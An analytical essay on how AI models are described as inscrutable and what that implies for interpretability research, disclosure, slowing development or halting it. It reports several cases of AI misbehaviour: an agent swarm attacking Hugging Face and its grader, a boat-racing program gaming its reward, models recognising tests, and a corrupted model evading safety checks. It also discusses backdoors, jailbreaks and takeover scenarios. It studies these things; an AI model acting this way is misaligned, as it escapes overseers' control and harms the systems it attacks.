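# Descriptions of AI models as inscrutable and their effect on safety research priorities

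## What is known and unknown about a trained model, and the phrases used for it

Inscrutability rhetoric is public or professional language that stresses that people do not understand how artificial intelligence (AI) models work inside. The term does not imply that the language is false. Researchers, company executives, journalists and campaigners all use such language, which has a few stock phrases. They call a model a "black box", say that AI systems are grown rather than built, or say outright that nobody knows how these systems work. A popular meme draws a language model as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction, behind a friendly mask.

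People draw different conclusions from descriptions of AI models as inscrutable. Some see a reason to fund research into the insides of models, while others see a reason to stop building more capable ones. Critics reply that these descriptions make software sound like magic. Who is right depends partly on which parts of a trained model people know and which they don't.

### How training sets the numbers

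Almost every AI model in the news is a neural network, a long chain of simple mathematical operations that turns one string of numbers into another. In a language model, the input numbers stand for words and the output numbers for guesses at the next word. The guesses also depend on the network's weights, or parameters, which are numbers that set how strongly each part of the network affects the next. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, a large language model can have billions or even trillions of weights, and researchers don't know how to choose good values in advance. They therefore start with random values and train the network on a single task, predicting the next word in a large amount of text. After each of trillions of attempts, an algorithm adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the right answer slightly more likely.

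People choose the model's architecture (the layout of its operations, now usually a transformer), the training data, and the training objective, which is a score. The training algorithm then sets the weights by adjusting them to improve that score.

A model with only one weight shows the whole procedure. Suppose the model multiplies its input x by a weight w, and the engineer wants it to learn the rule y = 2x from a single example: when x is 1, y should be 2. The engineer starts the weight at 0, measures error by squaring the gap between the prediction and the right answer, and picks a step size of 0.1. The rule for each update is then:

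- error = (w − 2)²
- slope of the error = 2 × (w − 2)
- new w = old w − 0.1 × slope

At w = 0 the slope is −4, so the weight moves to 0.4. The slope there is −3.2, so the weight moves to 0.72. Each further step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 2, and after twenty steps the weight is about 1.98. The engineer knows the rule completely and could do the calculations on paper, but nobody chose the values 0.4 and 0.72 or typed in the 2 that the weight is approaching.

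In a model with one weight, it is obvious what the weight does. This is less obvious in a model that multiplies x by one weight and the result by another. If both weights start at 1, the same procedure takes both to about 1.41. If they start at 2 and 0.5, they end near 2.12 and 0.94. Both pairs double the input, but neither weight in either pair represents doubling by itself. Real networks have many layers, and the standard method for setting their weights is backpropagation, which Kriegeskorte and Golan (2019) introduce in a primer for biologists. It calculates the slope for every weight in the network, so the principle is the same as in these small models.

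Companies then train the model further to follow instructions, please human raters and work through hard problems step by step. Sean Trott, in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, counts all of this as more or less known. People are surprised by the other abilities that emerge from training. Trott imagines engineers adjusting a machine of cogs and levers until it emits the right patterns of exhaust fumes, then finding that it can also drive. Similarly, training on word prediction produces models whose guesses are sensitive to grammar, to whether an event is plausible, or to what a character in a story knows.

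The usual word for this is emergence, meaning the appearance of abilities or structures that developers did not design. Calling an ability emergent does not settle whether anyone can explain it afterwards. The word is also used more narrowly for abilities that arrive suddenly as models grow. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, Chris Olah (2021) pointed out that overall performance improves smoothly with size while particular skills jump, as basic arithmetic does at around ten billion parameters. (Olah is a co-founder of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and leads a team there that studies the insides of models.) These jumps call for some caution, because Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) warn in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that tests that look only at answers can give a false picture of emergent abilities.

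### Five meanings of "we don't understand it"

Trott once submitted a manuscript on how language models determine what words mean in context. One reviewer objected that the field already knows, more or less, how such models work, so there was nothing left to study. Trott disagreed, but the two probably meant different things by understanding a model. "We don't understand it" can mean that nobody knows what arithmetic the model performs or why training works, or that nobody can explain a given output, predict the model's behaviour or steer it.

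Anyone who has a trained model's weights can read every one of them, and can also record its activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. Calling the model inscrutable is therefore false if it means that these numbers can't be read. If the weights are published, anyone with the hardware can inspect these numbers. For closed models such as ChatGPT, only the company's staff can, because the company keeps them secret from outsiders.

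Researchers only partly understand why training works. Calculus explains why a small enough step against the slope reduces the error. In 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah also describes scaling laws, under which a model's error falls along a strikingly straight line when researchers plot it against model size on logarithmic axes. These laws don't explain why the error falls this way or show which skills will appear as models grow. Trott says that researchers lack a thorough account of which capacities to expect from training, or why they develop at all. One hypothesis is that predicting text well pushes a model towards reconstructing whatever process produced the text.

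It is also still hard to explain why a model produces a given output. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that when a model summarises a financial document, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level" why it picks one word over another. Researchers could list every multiplication that led to the word, but the list would run to billions of lines and nobody would learn anything from it. Trott describes the difficulty as a gap between levels. Researchers know roughly what each type of component is for and exactly which calculations the model performs, but not much in between. Interpretability researchers can now trace the steps behind some outputs, so the claim that "nobody can explain any output" is too strong.

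Scaling laws let developers forecast a larger model's average error before they train it, and anyone can find out how a model responds to a particular prompt by running it. But nobody can tell from the weights how the model will respond across all the prompts that nobody has tried. Amodei gives the example of jailbreaks, tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, which people can discover only by experiment. The word "unpredictable" therefore seems fair if it refers to particular behaviours.

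The unqualified claim that models cannot be steered is also false. Developers steer models every day, and chat assistants could not exist otherwise. Developers can also intervene on a feature, which is a direction or pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. Amodei recalls "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude in which researchers turned up the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. It is still an open question whether steering works in situations that nobody has tested, and above all whether it prevents dangerous behaviour that a model shows only rarely.

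Outside AI, too, one of these meanings can apply without the others. Trott lists anaesthesia among the things that people understand less well than a toaster oven, but anaesthetists still control it well enough for surgery. Amodei mentions snowflakes and economies, which people understand in principle but not in detail. So evidence that one meaning applies is poor evidence that another does, and a speaker who infers "we can't control the model" from "we can't explain this output" needs a further argument.

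### Three senses of "black box"

Offert and Dhaliwal (2025), in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, say that scholars who write critically about AI took the phrase "black box" directly from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in machines and living things. In cybernetics, a black box is a device that an investigator studies without opening it, by varying its inputs and recording its outputs. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, date the complaint that AI systems are opaque back at least to 1974, when John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called opacity the field's "disease". They credit Frank Pasquale with popularising the black box in 2015 as a system whose inputs and outputs we can observe without being able to tell how one becomes the other.

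That definition combines two problems that have different remedies. One is closed access. A lender's scoring formula might fit on a single page and still be a black box to the applicant, because the lender won't show it. Casper and colleagues use the phrase strictly in this sense, in a scale adapted from software testing. An auditor with black-box access can only send queries and look at the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights, the activations and the ability to retrain the model. They add "outside-the-box" access, which covers material such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. A company could grant any of these kinds of access immediately.

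The other problem is unreadable internals, where an investigator has every number in the model but cannot say what the numbers do. Publishing a language model's weights solves the first problem but not this one. IBM uses "black box" in this sense on its website, in a passage that Offert and Dhaliwal quote. It calls the calculation a black box that is "impossible to interpret" and says that even the engineers who create the algorithm cannot explain what happens inside.

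Engineers also use "black box" in a third, technical sense, to describe how someone searches for a better result. Black-box optimisation is trial and error. In the one-weight model, it would mean trying 0.1 instead of 0, noticing that the error falls from 4 to 3.61, keeping the change and trying again. The worked example uses white-box optimisation, which computes how the weight affects the error and changes the weight accordingly. Casper and colleagues make the same distinction between attacks on a model that use only queries and attacks that need gradients, the slopes of the error. Ordinary training is therefore a white-box procedure that produces a model with unreadable internals. "AI models are black boxes" can be true of a given model in one of these three senses and false in the other two.

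### "Grown, not built"

The comparison with living things comes mostly from Olah and is older than the slogan. In the 80,000 Hours interview of August 2021, he asked listeners to imagine that an alien organism that could do what neural networks do had landed on Earth, and said that biologists would fight for the right to study it. In his note of October 2021, he called networks something like "a new, alien kind of organism" and likened training to alien evolution, but warned that these were loose analogies he might not stand by. The note does not mention growing. In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, from February 2023, Olah (2023) made the same point with a comparison from computing. Programmers write source code and compile it into a form that a machine can run, whereas training goes directly from an objective to a finished network, and "there was never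 anything like source code in the middle".

It is unclear when Olah first said "grown". He used the image in a November 2024 conversation, recorded in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*. In April 2025 Amodei wrote that Olah "is fond of saying" that AI systems are grown more than they are built, which suggests an established habit. You On AI Field Guide's *Grown, Not Crafted* ties the phrase in its title to Nate Soares, co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and Trott noticed the metaphor in discussions of that book. Pope Leo XIV's 2026 encyclical on AI describes modern systems as "more 'cultivated' than 'built'", as worded in P2P Foundation's *Magnifica Humanitas*. Olah (2026), in *Address by Christopher Olah*, told an audience at the Vatican in May that we understand an airplane because we designed every part of it, and that AI models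 "are not like that".

Gardening is the usual illustration. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, speaking to Quanta Magazine, compared a language model to a tomato plant that you have watered and weeded without knowing how it works. Amodei likens the gardener's choice of species, water, sunlight and trellis to the developer's choice of architecture, data and training algorithm, and says the detailed structure then forms by itself. Naomi Saphra, who also studies the insides of language models, takes her comparison from evolutionary biology, while many of her colleagues look to neuroscience. She told Quanta Magazine (2025) that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, a procedure related to the one in the worked example but used for models with many weights.

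The metaphor of growing a model is fair as an account of who decided what. Trott likes that "grow" can describe what both a plant and a farmer do, since people do create these systems. But he thinks the phrase doesn't convey what we fail to understand, or why. He now prefers to say that engineers know what a model is trained to do and how, but not always why it ends up doing other things, or how it does them. The metaphor also doesn't reflect how much access developers have to a model. They can read and copy every weight, or change one and run the model again on the same input, which no gardener can do with the cells of a plant.

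People draw different conclusions from the idea that AI models are grown rather than crafted. According to the Field Guide, Soares reasons that engineers could make a crafted system safe, though with difficulty, whereas a grown one poses a problem that nobody has ever solved. The P2P Foundation's commentary on the encyclical concludes that developers who cultivate a system bear more responsibility, because the outcome is harder to foresee. A biologist might say that grown things can be studied, since biology studies them.

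### Looking inside and testing from outside

Interpretability is research that tries to make a model's workings intelligible to people. Its most ambitious branch, mechanistic interpretability, tries to explain a model's behaviour by the computations that its weights and activations carry out. Neel Nanda, who works in the field, compared it on the podcast AXRP (2023) to recovering a compiled program's source code. In Olah's more detailed version of the analogy, the weights correspond to the compiled program, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the program's state at a given moment, and features to its variables. Researchers can also experiment on a model by recording its activations on one prompt, inserting them while it processes another, and observing how the answer changes. This technique has helped them find where a model stores certain facts.

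Evaluation is testing what a model does or can do, usually from its behaviour and without explaining its internals. An evaluator could give the one-weight model a 3 and check whether the output is close to 6. For a language model, evaluators run sets of test questions or search for prompts that produce harmful answers. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, and Casper and colleagues report that purely behavioural tests are unreliable at finding failures that typical test sets miss, such as jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on bad behaviour). Amodei sees deceit as especially difficult to test for, because asking a deceptive model about itself is a bit like asking a suspect whether he is a terrorist: you may learn something from how he answers, but you can't rely on it.

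### Not yet, or never

Phrases such as "nobody understands these systems" can also express either of two claims, and this ambiguity matters more than the others for what people should do. The unsolved claim is that people cannot yet understand advanced models or align them (get them to act reliably as people intend), though they might learn to. The impossibility claim is that no amount of research could make advanced models understandable or alignable. "Black box" and "grown, not built" could mean either, while IBM moves from the unsolved claim to the impossibility claim without argument when it uses the phrase "impossible to interpret".

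Amodei writes that for decades the conventional wisdom was that nobody could ever understand the insides of these models. Olah complained in his 2023 talk that people treat interpretability as either trivial or hopeless, when it might be "merely very hard". He guessed that reverse-engineering any interesting network would be harder than reverse-engineering the Linux kernel, the enormous core of a widely used operating system, with no prior knowledge of it. He also remarked that nobody takes the difficulty of biology as proof that we can never understand cells. This analogy doesn't refute the impossibility claim, but it rightly puts the burden of proof on those who make it. Researchers' inability to explain today's models directly supports the claim that the problem is unsolved. The impossibility claim needs a separate argument that some limit would remain even with more time, better tools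 and cleverer people.

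## The case that ignorance of models calls for more research into them

If people do not yet understand advanced models but could learn to, one response is to learn faster. Amodei made that case at length in April 2025, and Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, made a darker version of it six months later. Critics have questioned whether the two men mean it, because both help run a company that builds the systems they describe as poorly understood.

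### Amodei's argument

Amodei says that developers grow AI systems more than they build them. He calls the resulting ignorance of how these systems work essentially unprecedented for a technology, and says that people outside the field are right to worry about it.

Amodei then argues that opacity distorts the debate over misalignment. Developers struggle to rule out harmful, unintended behaviour because they cannot predict it from a model's mechanisms. They also struggle to show that the danger is real, because they cannot observe deceptive reasoning inside a model as it happens. That left only theoretical arguments, which some people found compelling and others laughable, and he sympathised with both. This step is important to the case because it makes ignorance a reason for research whichever side is right, since even someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated should want a method that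 could show that.

Some of the problems he lists are unrelated to rogue AI. Lenders can't use an opaque model for mortgage decisions where the law requires an explanation. Biologists get good predictions about proteins from AI but learn little biology from them. Developers can't tell what dangerous knowledge a model contains, or block every jailbreak that might extract it.

The case for this research also depends on its having some prospect of success. Amodei points to recent progress in finding features and tracing how they combine. He also cites an exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some of them using interpretability tools. In the long run he wants something like a brain scan for models that would probably reveal faults such as a tendency to lie or seek power.

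In a footnote, Amodei compares this scan to a test set, the examples that engineers keep out of training to check whether a model has learned a task or only memorised the answers. If developers trained a model until its scan looked healthy, the model might be no safer. He therefore advises great caution about training on interpretability results, and even about consulting them too often while adjusting the training. Developers would use the scan to diagnose problems and would still need other methods to fix them.

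Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, but thought that AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On that timeline, the research would come too late, so he wanted both to speed it up and to delay the moment when it is needed. He asked companies and universities to put more people on interpretability. He asked governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. He did not ask governments to mandate scans, since nobody yet knew what such a law should require. He also wanted export controls to keep advanced chips from China, which might give democracies a lead of one or two years. Democracies could use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

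In another footnote, Amodei half admits a problem with that last step. A lead helps interpretability only if the leaders slow down, and he was "quite skeptical" that companies would, even within democratic countries, given how much money AI is worth. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger might just make a slowdown possible, but that no such evidence existed and that interpretability was the most likely source of it. So interpretability research needs time that it probably won't get until it has produced that evidence.

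The essay also opens by ruling out a halt. After calling technical progress inexorable, Amodei writes, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He uses the opacity of models to argue for research instead of a pause, but he rules out the pause by claiming that progress is unstoppable, which has nothing to do with opacity. A reader who accepts everything he says about opacity but thinks progress can be stopped could reasonably want a pause.

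### The 2027 goal

Amodei's personal bet was that the full scan would arrive between 2030 and 2035. In the same essay, he said Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The company may have set a deliberately ambitious target, or it may have meant something less than the full scan. He did not say what counts as a problem or how anyone would show that a method catches most of them. "Most" could also leave out the rare, well-hidden problems that worry him elsewhere in the essay.

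Anthropic's interpretability team had mainly pursued a complete account of how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) reported that over the past year the team had moved a good deal of its effort to research that should help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers have relied on reading what models write, including their reasoning before an answer, and this is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have misbehaved in ways that need explaining, including attacks on real computer systems.

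Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a less flattering account of the field as a whole, in which methods that had worked on toy models disappointed on real ones and researchers gave up hope of a single master technique. Urgency and disappointment could both have contributed to the shift away from full understanding as the main aim, but that shift does not mean giving up on the 2027 goal. A smoke alarm detects most fires without explaining how they started, and a team that concentrates on catching misbehaviour may be closer to a detector than one that wants to explain everything.

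Still, Anthropic's 2026 documents suggest that it did not yet have the detector. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concludes that severe misalignment running unnoticed through a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". The report bases that conclusion on four weaker arguments, about earlier models, deliberately corrupted training, the training actually used, and an assessment of the models' alignment. Among the limitations it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company also warned investors about this possible awareness in its draft IPO prospectus, calling it a significant limitation on its ability to assess safety. A reliable view of a model's internals would matter most when a model may recognise tests, because its good behaviour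 during a test then proves little.

### From disclosure to a slower pace

Amodei's demands on governments grew over the next year and a half. In June 2025 he opposed a Republican plan to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years and asked for a national transparency standard, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. In January 2026 he still warned against "doomerism", meaning both the belief that disaster is inevitable and calls for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that this caricatured people who were more worried than Amodei. By June 2026, Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block a model's release.

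In September 2026, Amodei asked for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), for two reasons other than the opacity of models. The first was that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents, during a test of their hacking skills, attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to and tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

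Opacity plays a smaller part in this essay than it did in 2025, when Amodei traced many of the risks of AI to it. In 2026 he says faster progress would make it worse, since self-improving AI could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. He also lists interpretability among the things to work on in the time gained by slowing down, alongside alignment, better testing and what The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports as "operational excellence". Amodei says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the day were too weak to teach anyone much about dangerous ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks a delay is worthwhile now because current models are worth studying, so his case for slowing down is still partly a case for research.

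The Hugging Face attack also counts against part of the 2025 essay. Amodei had expected the decisive evidence of danger to come from inside a model, but models' behavior changed his mind. People can evidently find alarming evidence despite opacity, but opacity may still prevent them from finding reassuring evidence, because an incident reveals one failure and is little evidence about failures that have not happened yet. Opacity also makes incidents harder to explain. Lindsey writes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

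Amodei's view of disclosure changed too. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but he admitted that the company still chooses what goes into them, as Ball (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. He proposed giving outside evaluators the access an employee has, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not its rivals followed. Ball, who writes about technical documentation, replies that better knowledge of models will do little for the public if it never reaches the pages that users read. She points out that Anthropic had published research on a deliberately corrupted model that tried to evade the safety checks in Anthropic's coding tool, while the tool's security page described only outside threats.

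In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) nevertheless calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" and proposes laws that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He thus treats the unsolved claim as a reason for research and a slower pace, and would treat something close to the impossibility claim as a reason to halt.

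### Clark's creature

In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech given at a conference in Berkeley, Clark (2025) recalled being afraid as a child of shapes in his dark bedroom, which turned out to be clothes on a chair when he switched on the light. With AI, he told the audience, we switch on the light and find that the creatures are there. He said that we face "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and that people who call it a mere tool want everyone to go back to sleep.

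Clark had two kinds of evidence for this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released the month before, showed more signs of situational awareness, sometimes acting as though it knew that it was an AI system. The older evidence came from a 2016 experiment, when he and Amodei both worked at OpenAI. They trained a program to play a boat-racing game for points, and it learned to drive in circles, repeatedly catching fire, because it could keep hitting the same high-scoring target without finishing the race. Clark sees no difference between that boat and a language model that pursues some confusing measure of helpfulness.

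Anyone who watches the recording of the boat and knows how the game awards points can see why the boat does what it does, so it is a poor example of a mystery. It does support the worry that developers will reward behaviour they don't want, but this worry would remain even if every weight in the model were readable. Situational awareness is better evidence for Clark's point about ignorance, because a test is less informative if the model acts differently when it recognises the test.

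After the speech, someone asked whether the argument depended on machines being truly self-aware. Clark answered in a preamble to the published text that this was "not load-bearing at all". He wrote that whether a model is conscious or only playing the part of a person, something complex is going on inside it that nobody can fully explain or predict, and that this is frightening enough. This is the right defence, since a model can spoil a test without having any experiences. But one passage of the speech does rely on self-awareness. Clark says there that AI systems are increasingly self-aware and will "therefore" end up thinking for themselves about how they want to be designed. He would need to base that claim on the systems' behaviour instead.

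His practical demand was milder than his imagery. He asked the public to force AI companies to publish what they know, including data on jobs, users' mental health and misaligned models, so that rules for sharing information would be in place before a crisis. A company can't publish an explanation it doesn't have, but outsiders would learn what it has tested, what went wrong and how much it still can't explain.

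### Sincere alarm or commercial interest

In mid-October 2025 David Sacks, an AI adviser to President Trump, responded to the speech on X. He accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. A company engages in regulatory capture when it bends rules to serve itself, for instance by supporting requirements that only large firms can afford. Amodei rejected the charge in a public statement a week later, pointing out that SB 53, a California transparency law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

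The speech itself can't settle this. Suppose you think that Anthropic is equally likely to be sincere or calculating, and that either kind of company would give such a speech nine times out of ten. Hearing the speech should leave you exactly where you started. You learn something only from acts that one motive makes likelier than the other. If a sincere company would take some costly step six times in ten and a calculating one twice in ten, seeing the step should move you from even odds to three to one. (The numbers are invented, and real companies have mixed motives. Amodei said openly in 2025 that Anthropic would try to profit from interpretability in industries that pay for explanations.)

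Anthropic's record includes several such steps. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints a list that Amodei wrote in reply to a critic, Nathan Calvin. It includes withholding the Mythos models from general release between February and June 2026, filtering biology questions so strictly that competitors use it as a selling point, and refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. The Mythos delay is the most informative, because Amodei says Anthropic probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. His support for chip export controls is less informative, since the controls also hold back Chinese rivals, though he says they have caused trouble with partners Anthropic depends on.

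Calvin lists actions by Anthropic that support the opposite view. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, it dropped its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. It also circulated a draft bill that would override much of state AI law and, in Calvin's view, make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a model. Amodei defended the new policy as necessary flexibility and conceded that the company could have handled the bill better. The bill is the best evidence for a charge of capture, though of a different kind from the one Sacks made, because he complained of too much state regulation and the bill would have overridden much of it.

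The IPO is a further test, since a company has good reason to sound safe to potential investors. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, notes that some readers took the September essay for marketing ahead of the sale. Yet Wang and Soni counted roughly 80 pages of risks in the 261-page main body of the draft prospectus, compared with about 38 of 277 pages for SpaceX. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because omitting a risk invites lawsuits and lawyers would have insisted on many of those pages anyway. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the public version played down the danger and mentioned existential risk only briefly. This fits poorly with the theory that Anthropic frightens people to impress investors, and better with the theory that it saves its alarm for lawmakers. Ordinary legal caution would explain it equally well.

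Anthropic said that about 6% of its research computing went to safety in a sample week in July 2026, which seems little for a company that considers ignorance of its models so dangerous. But Amodei had written that many parts of interpretability don't need huge amounts of computing, so the share of staff might be a better measure. The boat experiment is better evidence that the concern isn't just promotion, because he and Clark were publishing worries about AI behaving in unintended ways in 2016, years before Anthropic existed.

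The record makes it unlikely that the alarm is only a sales technique, but commercial interest may still have an influence, most likely on the choice of remedy. "We do not understand these models" is compatible with research, disclosure, a slower pace or a halt. Each remedy that Amodei proposed in 2025 left Anthropic free to keep building. In 2026 he asked for more, but he presented coordinated pacing as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Anthropic has since done so a little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Amodei as saying that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Someone who distrusts Anthropic can therefore accept its claims about opacity, which other researchers can check, and still be suspicious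 of its claim that nobody can stop AI development.

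## The case for stopping, and the stronger claim that understanding is impossible

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree with Amodei that developers grow AI systems without knowing what goes on inside them, but they conclude that everyone should stop building more capable ones. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has turned from technical research towards campaigning, and they make their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Other writers go further and say that no amount of research could make advanced models understandable. Yudkowsky and Soares want more interpretability research, which someone who thinks understanding is impossible has little reason to support, so grouping them all together as pessimists obscures this difference.

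### From "grown, not crafted" to a halt

The slogan is only the start of the argument. Pieced together from the book's website and Soares's essays, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Developers grow AI systems by training, so they don't know what a system is aiming at.
2. Training doesn't reliably produce the aims that developers want. A system may pick up aims that went along with reward in training but lead elsewhere later.
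3. Companies are on course to build systems that are far more capable than people and that pursue outcomes over long periods.
4. A system like that with the wrong aims could take control from people, and would probably want a world with nothing in it that people value.
5. People would not get a second try, because the first failure of this kind would be the last.
6. At the present pace, nobody will understand these systems well enough to get their aims right before someone builds one.
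7. Everyone should therefore stop.

Soares illustrates the second premise with evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but left them with a taste for ice cream and the wit to invent birth control. (Critics reply that training adjusts a network far more directly than evolution ever adjusted a brain.)

Only the first premise and part of the sixth are about opacity. Chess programs that use neural networks are also opaque and play far better than any person, but they have no goals beyond the game, and nobody campaigns to halt them. An opaque technology is also tolerable if people can learn from its failures. Doctors made anaesthesia safer without fully understanding it, because they could continue to improve their methods after patients died. And with enough time, people could do the research first, which is more or less what Amodei hoped for in 2025. The call for a halt therefore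 depends on superhuman capability, the lack of a second try and too little time. Opacity matters because it stops developers from checking a system's aims before they switch it on.

The premise about a second try is the hardest to test. Soares imagines a country that wants to know whether Bob would make a safe dictator and first makes him pretend dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but he knows that the townspeople can still beat him up, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of what he would do with an army. Researchers can put an AI system in a simulation where it seems to have real power, but they then need a theory to justify assuming that the simulation resembles the real thing in the ways that matter, and new theories often fail in new conditions. Newton's mechanics, for example, can get a satellite into orbit but fails for a probe travelling at close to the speed of light.

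One answer is to make the simulation so convincing that a dangerous system gives itself away in it. That answer is weaker than it was a few years ago, because Anthropic has since listed models' ability to recognise tests among the limits of its safety assessments. On the other side, the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a real failure outside the laboratory, and people did get a second try. Yudkowsky and Soares can fairly reply that any failure people survive must have come from a system too weak to count. But then survivable incidents can't confirm or refute the premise, which has to rest on reasoning about systems that nobody has built.

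### How far interpretability has to go

On the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares have a page called *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, and their answer is "No." They are partly responding to an exaggeration from the other side. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told the American president, and later the British Parliament, that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known this was false. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, conceded under questioning that it wasn't true.

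Yudkowsky and Soares use Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Garry Kasparov, as their example of a program that people really understood. They say its engineers could have explained exactly what every number in it meant and predicted with some confidence how the program would behave if one were changed. They estimate that all interpretability work so far has reached less than a thousandth of that level of understanding, a figure they say they did not calculate but stand by.

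Deep Blue's engineers knew that the program was built to win at chess and that it chose moves by searching through possible moves and scoring positions. They knew this even though they could not predict its next move, since anyone who could would have been able to beat Kasparov themselves. People would most like to have this kind of knowledge about an advanced AI system's aims, and getting it may not require knowing what every number in the system means.

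Yudkowsky and Soares also guess that interpretability is only between 1/50 and 1/5,000 of the way to being able to deal with AI's main problems. They don't say what the fractions measure, but hypothetical growth rates show how much the difference between them matters. If useful understanding doubled every year, a field 1/50 of the way there would finish in under six years, and a field 1/5,000 of the way there in a little over twelve. If it doubled every two years, the wait would be about eleven or twenty-five years. Amodei's bet of five to ten years is near the optimistic end of this range, so he and they disagree less about opacity than their conclusions suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the field can catch up at its current pace, because each new generation of models is much more complex than the last.

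A decade ago they urged a large philanthropic foundation to spend a billion dollars on interpretability research if it could find a way to, and they say they would still give that advice. Yudkowsky describes applauding a demonstration by Transluce, an independent research lab, in late 2024. Models at the time often said that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce examined which activations were strong when a small model, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, made this mistake, and found that some of the strongest were related to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those activations, the model got the answer right. Yudkowsky had never seen anyone debug a language model's thinking so directly, but he noted that the same fix would have been trivial in a five-line program.

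### "We know almost nothing"

People who defend Yudkowsky's bleak summaries of the field argue that we still have almost no idea how a large language model works, because nobody alive could write by hand the algorithms it has learned. Soares uses a similar test for a mature science, in which researchers would show their understanding by writing small programs that do parts of what trained models do and that nobody previously knew how to write.

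Passing this test would be excellent evidence of understanding. Anyone can pass it for a model with one weight that has learned to double its input, by writing "multiply by two". Failing it is much weaker evidence of a lack of understanding, because knowledge comes in degrees and only the highest degree is enough to pass. Someone may know a video game well enough to edit its saved files and exploit its bugs without being able to program it, and neuroscientists know a lot about the brain but can't build one.

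Safety may also require something easier than writing the algorithm. A hard sudoku takes most people a while to solve, but checking a completed grid takes only a minute. If researchers could check a model for one dangerous property, such as a plan to mislead its overseers, it wouldn't matter much that they couldn't have written the rest. The test therefore supports the true and important claim that we can't reconstruct these models, but showing that we know almost nothing about them would require an inventory of what researchers do know.

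### Understanding as a danger

Soares has another reason for wanting a halt. He expects that anyone who saw in detail how a language model works would find a mess of hacks and coincidences, and that cleaning it up would make the model more capable before anyone learned to direct it. If so, safety research will always be behind, because others can use each new insight to build more capable models. This is one of his replies to people who are reassured by developers' full access to the weights.

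The Transluce demonstration is a small example of what Soares has in mind, since the intervention that explained the mistake also made the model better at comparing numbers. One example does not establish a general rule that capabilities benefit first. Soares offers that rule as a prediction, and testing it would require tracing which interpretability results have gone into more powerful models and which into safer ones.

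His worry is also hard to reconcile with recommending the billion dollars of spending. The two would be consistent if a halt came first, because nobody would then be allowed to use the insights to build something stronger. But he and Yudkowsky say they would recommend the spending today, with no halt in place, so they presumably think the risk is worth taking.

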